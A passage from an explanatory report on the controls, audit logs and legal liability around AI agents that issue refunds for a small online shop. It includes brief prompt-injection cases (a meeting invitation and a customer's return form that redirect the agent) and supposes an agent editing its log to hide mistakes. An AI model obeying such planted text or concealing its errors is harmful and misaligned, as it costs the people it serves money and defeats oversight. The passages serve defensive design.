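When agent A asks, the sum is $447 + $0 + $45 = $492, so the software reserves $45. When agent B asks, the sum is $447 + $45 + $45 = $537, so B has to wait. The software must do the comparison and the reservation as one indivisible step, which ordinary databases can do. Otherwise, both agents could pass the comparison before the software reserved anything for either. This can happen with a shared spreadsheet that each workflow run reads and then updates.

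*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, distinguishes a reservation from a check made in advance that sets nothing aside. It also specifies what happens to a reservation afterwards. For the shop's refunds, the rules would be:

- If Shopify confirms the refund, the reserved amount becomes a paid amount.
- If the refund definitely never started, the software releases the reservation.
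- If the outcome is unclear, the full amount continues to count.

The last rule matters after a timeout. Suppose agent A's request to n8n times out and the software releases the $45 reserved for it. Agent B then uses that $45 for another refund, agent A's request goes through late, and the total is again $537. Keeping the reservation prevents this, but it can also block valid refunds. Two timeouts would tie up $90 until somebody checked with Shopify.

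A retry of a refund should reuse the original reservation as well as the idempotency key, or the software would count the $45 twice. Restarting an agent mustn't reset its budget. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which deals with model usage, counts work in progress against the cap and gives no new allowance to an agent that has restarted or changed its name.

The shop could avoid a shared counter by giving each agent its own $250 budget. Neither could then spend the other's money, but some of the budget would go unused. One agent could pay the scarf refund and four $45 refunds, for $222, and the other could pay five $45 refunds, for $225. That makes nine $45 refunds, compared with ten under a shared counter.

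Code that splits a budget also needs to reject negative amounts. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that subtracts an agent's allowance from its parent's when the parent hands over work. An early version, since fixed, accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $500 could have handed over minus $100 and ended up with $600. The shop's counter needs the same protection, because a "refund" of minus $45 would make room for another real refund.

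### A record that someone can challenge

On Tuesday morning the customer with the gloves asks where her $42 is. If the log contains only "refund refused", the owner can't tell whether the customer, the agent or the rule was at fault.

Surapani and colleagues list what a log should contain: the original instruction, the authority behind the action, the data going in and out, the chain of delegation, the decision and its reason, and links to the sources that led to it. For the gloves, with a few additions for payments, the record might look like this:

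| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | The owner's exact message, her sign-in and the time |
| Authority | Refunds for returned items at the price paid, today only |
| Agent | The refund agent, with no helper involved |
| Proposed dispatch | $420 for the gloves, with its idempotency key |
| Sources | The customer's form says $42, and Shopify's price is $42 |
| Decision | Refused under the $100 limit, with the version of the rules |
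| Daily total | $42 before and $42 after |
| Result | Nothing sent to n8n |

The owner can now see that the agent added a zero, and she can pay the $42. For a refund that did go out, the result would be the refund identifier and the amount Shopify confirmed.

Records of refusals matter as much as records of payments, because when a customer is wrongly refused a payment, no payment record shows the mistake. In a worked example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to a stranger. The software refuses the action and shows the user what the assistant tried to do and which text prompted it. The user can confirm the refusal, allow the action once or allow a narrower version.

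An agent that can edit the log could hide its mistakes. To guard against this, each record can include a fingerprint of the record before it, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate all the fingerprints, so the shop should also include the log in its separate copy of its records, where the agent can't reach it.

The log can itself become a privacy problem, since it may collect names, addresses and complaints from every return. Paduraru and colleagues suggest storing identifiers, fingerprints and shortened values instead of full contents. But Kurady and colleagues warn that if a step deletes its evidence, nobody can recalculate its result later. The shop can keep the order number in the log and leave the address in Shopify, provided it keeps the return forms for as long as customers may dispute a refund.

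The shop may also have to combine several logs. Zapier lets an account's most senior administrators review any user's tool calls, and Enterprise accounts can set how long Zapier keeps them. But Zapier may never receive the owner's original message, and n8n and Shopify each hold other parts of the record. If the host gives every dispatch an identifier and passes it along, the owner can match the entries. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

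Even a complete record can prove only that someone signed in as the owner and made the request, not that the owner understood what the agent would do with it.

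## Who is responsible for a dispatch

Suppose a sentence in a customer's return form leads the shop's agent to refund her $95 for a lamp she never sent back. The questions of who caused the refund, who is bound by it and who pays for it can have different answers.

The refund happened because the customer wrote the sentence, the model followed it, and the owner's workflow paid without checking for a parcel. Shopify will still treat the refund as the shop's own act, because it came from the shop's app with a valid token. The shop loses $95 immediately. It may have a good claim against the customer, but pursuing it could easily cost more than that, so the shop will probably bear the loss.

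If the agent instead refuses a valid $42 refund, the shop still owes the customer the money. An EU consumer who withdraws from an online purchase in time generally has a right to repayment within 14 days of telling the seller, although the seller can hold the refund until it receives the goods or proof that they were posted. The shop's daily limit doesn't extend that deadline.

### What the contracts put on the shop

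Shopify tells merchants that they are responsible for any incorrect change a connected AI tool makes to their store. Shopify doesn't review or approve what the tool does, and it expects merchants to monitor their stores for changes. Section 9.9 of its terms also makes merchants responsible for their use of third-party services, any data they share with those services, and their own legal duties to customers.

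Once a merchant authorises sharing data with an AI tool, that data leaves Shopify's environment. The AI company's terms and privacy policy then apply, and Shopify can't control how the company uses the data or how long it keeps it.

Shopify's *Terms of Service* also make the store owner responsible for breaches by "employees, agents or subcontractors", so if Ben misuses a tool in breach of the terms, the owner is responsible to Shopify. "Agents" presumably has its older legal meaning here, people or companies that act for someone else. A lawyer could argue about whether it covers software, but the answer would change little, because Shopify already holds the merchant responsible for what connected tools do.

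These terms apply only between the shop and Shopify, so they don't stop the shop from claiming its money back from the customer or from the company that built the agent.

A shop can take on some of this risk at Zapier without having chosen to. Zapier turns MCP on by default for every account, and members can then create their own servers. It stores customer data in the United States unless the customer has agreed otherwise. According to its documentation, Enterprise customers' data stays out of AI training by default, so a small shop on a cheaper plan should check what applies to its data. Zapier can cut off an account's MCP access immediately on request, but it tells customers to ask their account manager, which a small shop may not have.

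That documentation covers access and data. To find out who pays when a Zapier action goes wrong, the owner has to read the shop's agreement with Zapier, especially any cap on liability. Software companies often limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. On a hypothetical $30-a-month plan, that cap would be $360, much less than the $900 that the thief with the stolen Shopify credential took.

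n8n offers even less to a shop that runs the free version on its own server. Its Sustainable Use License provides the software as is, without a warranty, and excludes liability for damages as far as the law allows. Customers of n8n's cloud service have a separate agreement. On the shop's own server, n8n the company doesn't run anything for the shop, so most operating mistakes there would be the shop's anyway.

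### When an automated act binds its user

American law dealt with automated contracts long before language models existed. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to one without human review. Under Section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing.

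Suppose the shop lets its agent restock, and the agent orders 500 scarves from a supplier's automated store when the owner wanted 50. By default, the supplier can hold the shop to the order, even though no person on either side saw it. The official comments to UETA describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also discuss the possibility of programs that learn and act autonomously, and leave it to the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to them.

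Under Section 10, a customer who types 11 scarves instead of 1 into the shop's ordering agent can cancel if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. To cancel, she must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The shop can't take this right away in its terms.

The same rule doesn't help the shop with its 500 scarves, because it protects an individual who makes a mistake, and here the software made it. The shop may be able to undo the contract if it had agreed a checking procedure with the supplier, such as confirming any order above 100, and only the supplier failed to follow it. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies. Courts are more willing to undo a contract if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake, so the shop would have a stronger case if it had never ordered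 more than 50 scarves before.

A refund is usually a payment under the original sale, not a new contract, and the law generally lets a business recover money it paid by mistake. The customer who received $84 for a $42 scarf therefore probably owes the shop $42, though the shop will have difficulty collecting it. She may have a defence if she spent the money in good faith on something she wouldn't otherwise have bought.

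An agent can also cost the shop money by giving customers wrong information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. According to the tribunal's summary, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees, even though the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy.

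The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, meaning careless false information that someone relied on, although the decision is often cited as showing that a chatbot's promises bind its owner. Moffatt had bought the ticket because of what the chatbot said. If the shop's agent wrongly emails a customer that $95 is on its way, she would have a much weaker claim of this kind unless she acted on the email. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts.

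### Who answers for the customers' data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to an American shop if it offers goods to people in the EU. The controller is the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. For a refund, the roles would usually be these:

| Party | Usual role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
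| The shop | Controller | Nothing in an ordinary refund |
| Shopify | Processor for the shop's order records | Using the data for its own purposes |
| Model provider, on business terms | Processor | Training its own models on the data |
| Zapier | Processor | Using the data for its own purposes |
| n8n on a rented server | No role for n8n; the hosting company is a processor | Moving to n8n's cloud service |

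If the shop has its own Zapier account, Zapier is normally the shop's processor, not a subcontractor of the model provider, even though the data may pass through the model provider first. The shop therefore needs a data processing agreement with both the model provider and Zapier. Zapier's suppliers, such as the one that stores its data, are sub-processors, and Zapier needs the shop's authorisation to use them.

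If Ben copies return forms into his personal chatbot account, the shop probably has no agreement covering that data. Zapier stores data in the United States, so a shop established in the EU also needs a legal basis for sending it there.

A customer who suffers harm from a GDPR violation can claim compensation. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the shop's lawful instructions. If both the shop and a processor are responsible, the customer can claim the full amount from either, and whichever one pays can recover the other's share. If an intermediary acting as a processor has a breach, it must tell the shop without undue delay. The shop generally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

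### How much of the EU AI Act reaches a refund agent

The EU AI Act places few requirements on an agent that only handles refunds. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and refunds aren't on the list of high-risk uses. If the shop used the same agent to rank applicants for Ben's job, that use would probably be high-risk.

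In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses on the list, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The delay gives the shop more time if it ranks applicants, but does not affect refunds.

Some other rules can apply to an ordinary shop. The provider of an AI system that deals directly with people must make sure they know it is AI, unless that is obvious. This covers an agent that answers customers' emails, but not one that only sends refund requests to n8n. A shop that buys a chat agent can expect the seller to meet this duty, but a shop that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name may be the provider.

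The Act also bans everyone from certain practices, including manipulation that causes serious harm. As first adopted, it required companies to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. The European Commission proposed softening that duty, so the shop should check the amended text. These rules do not cover who pays for a wrong refund.

### When the user agrees and the service objects

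Shopify invites merchants to connect AI tools, but Amazon's position is that an agent needs more than the account owner's permission to act in Amazon's store. Its lawsuit against Perplexity is the leading American case on whether that permission is enough.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. On October 31, 2025, Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into the Amazon store and refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported a temporary ban on Comet's purchases from Amazon. An appeals court suspended the ban about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity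 AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, overturned the ban. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for moving around the page. The browser on the user's computer, rather than Perplexity's servers, contacts Amazon. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which supported Perplexity, described this arrangement, and the court found that description consistent with both companies' accounts.

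The CFAA applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without permission. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) adds that the court was worried about ordinary shoppers. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so Amazon's reading could have made its customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

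The ruling leaves open whether a user's permission is enough. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court didn't decide whether Perplexity acted without authorisation. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's warning that its decision doesn't cover other claims, such as torts (civil wrongs like negligence or trespass). According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now take action against its users.

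On September 10 the Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint and blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) describes both moves as relying on contract law. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to.

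Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment details because it uses them from secure storage.

At a hearing on November 20, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On December 1, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge had cut parts of the amended lawsuit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon must still prove those claims. If the phone assistant turns out to reach Amazon from Perplexity's own servers, the reasoning of the August ruling may not protect the company there.

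This matters for connectors because most of them work differently from Comet on a computer. When the shop's agent uses Zapier, Zapier's servers contact Shopify directly. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid such direct connections. Zapier's position is still safe because Shopify issued the token and allows the access.

If Shopify withdrew that consent, the older case *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) would be more relevant. The Ninth Circuit found that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had given it permission. The August ruling distinguished that case without overruling it, so a company whose own servers make the requests can't safely rely on the user's permission once the service has objected. The argument under the hacking laws is stronger for an agent running in the owner's own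 browser, but Shopify could still enforce its terms against the shop.

Amazon and Perplexity each have a reasonable argument about what the law should be. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a store that can exclude any agent can also exclude agents that compete with its own products or ignore its advertising. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity says this is Amazon's real motive, because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its ads. Requiring agents to identify themselves would meet Amazon's objection to secrecy without giving it a veto, although stores could use the identification to block them.

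### Guidance that isn't law

Two sets of guidance are more specific than the law about how to build a connector. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper with questions about how an organisation should identify an agent, limit what it may do, link its actions to the person behind them and keep usable records. The centre invited comments on a possible demonstration project, and the paper doesn't set requirements.

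OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The entries that matter most for connectors are an attacker changing the agent's goal, misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and compromised components from suppliers. OWASP generally advises giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. At the shop, that would rule out letting Ben's agent use Dana's connection or letting a refund agent enable new Zapier actions.

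Neither document is binding law, and nobody will fine the shop for ignoring them, but they may matter in a dispute. A customer's contract can require a vendor to follow such guidance, and a court deciding whether a vendor was careless may consider what the industry already regarded as good practice.

### Who should carry the loss

The argument for leaving the loss with the user is that she chose the agent, benefits from its work and can limit its permissions. Adding a check on refunds over $100 takes her perhaps an hour, and she would have less reason to do it if somebody else paid for every wrong refund. The strongest objection is that she can't control the most important cause of wrong refunds, which is how a model reacts to a hostile return form.

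Only the agent's provider can improve the product for all its customers at once. Suppose 10,000 shops each lose $95 a year to bad refunds, $950,000 in total, and the provider could halve these losses by spending $200,000. The fix would save the shops $475,000 a year, but each would gain only $47.50, so none would pay for it alone. Making the provider liable for the losses would give it a reason to pay for the fix.

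The objection to making the provider liable is that it doesn't choose what customers connect. The same agent is fairly safe with a $100 limit but dangerous with an unlimited token, so careful shops would pay higher prices to cover careless ones. Providers might also refuse to handle payments at all. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states had to adopt by December 9, 2026, treat software as a product, but they compensate individuals for harms such as injury or damage to private property, so they wouldn't cover money a shop lost on refunds.

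Shopify is well placed to stop a bad refund because it sees the order and can detect repeated payments. Credit cards offer a precedent for holding it responsible, since US law limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised use to $50, which gives the card's issuer a strong reason to detect fraud. The comparison is imperfect because a stolen card is used by someone without permission, while a misled agent's request comes from the shop's own app. If Shopify had to pay for bad refunds anyway, it might exclude outside agents and allow only its own, which would give it the kind of control that Amazon wants.

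The fairest rule would probably depend on whose part failed. In the case of the customer who received $84 for a $42 scarf, the shop should bear the extra $42 if its workflow made a new idempotency key for the retry. The agent's vendor should pay if it had promised to keep the key and its software lost it. Shopify should pay if it received the same key twice and still issued two refunds. For a refund caused by a hostile form, the shop could bear losses within the limits it set, and the vendor could bear any loss above a limit it had promised its product would enforce.

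That rule needs good records and contracts that follow it, and a small shop can't negotiate for these with Shopify or a large AI company. Unless her agreements entitle her to repayment, the owner may not get back any of the money she loses, so she should keep the daily limit, currently $500, to an amount she could afford to lose in a day.
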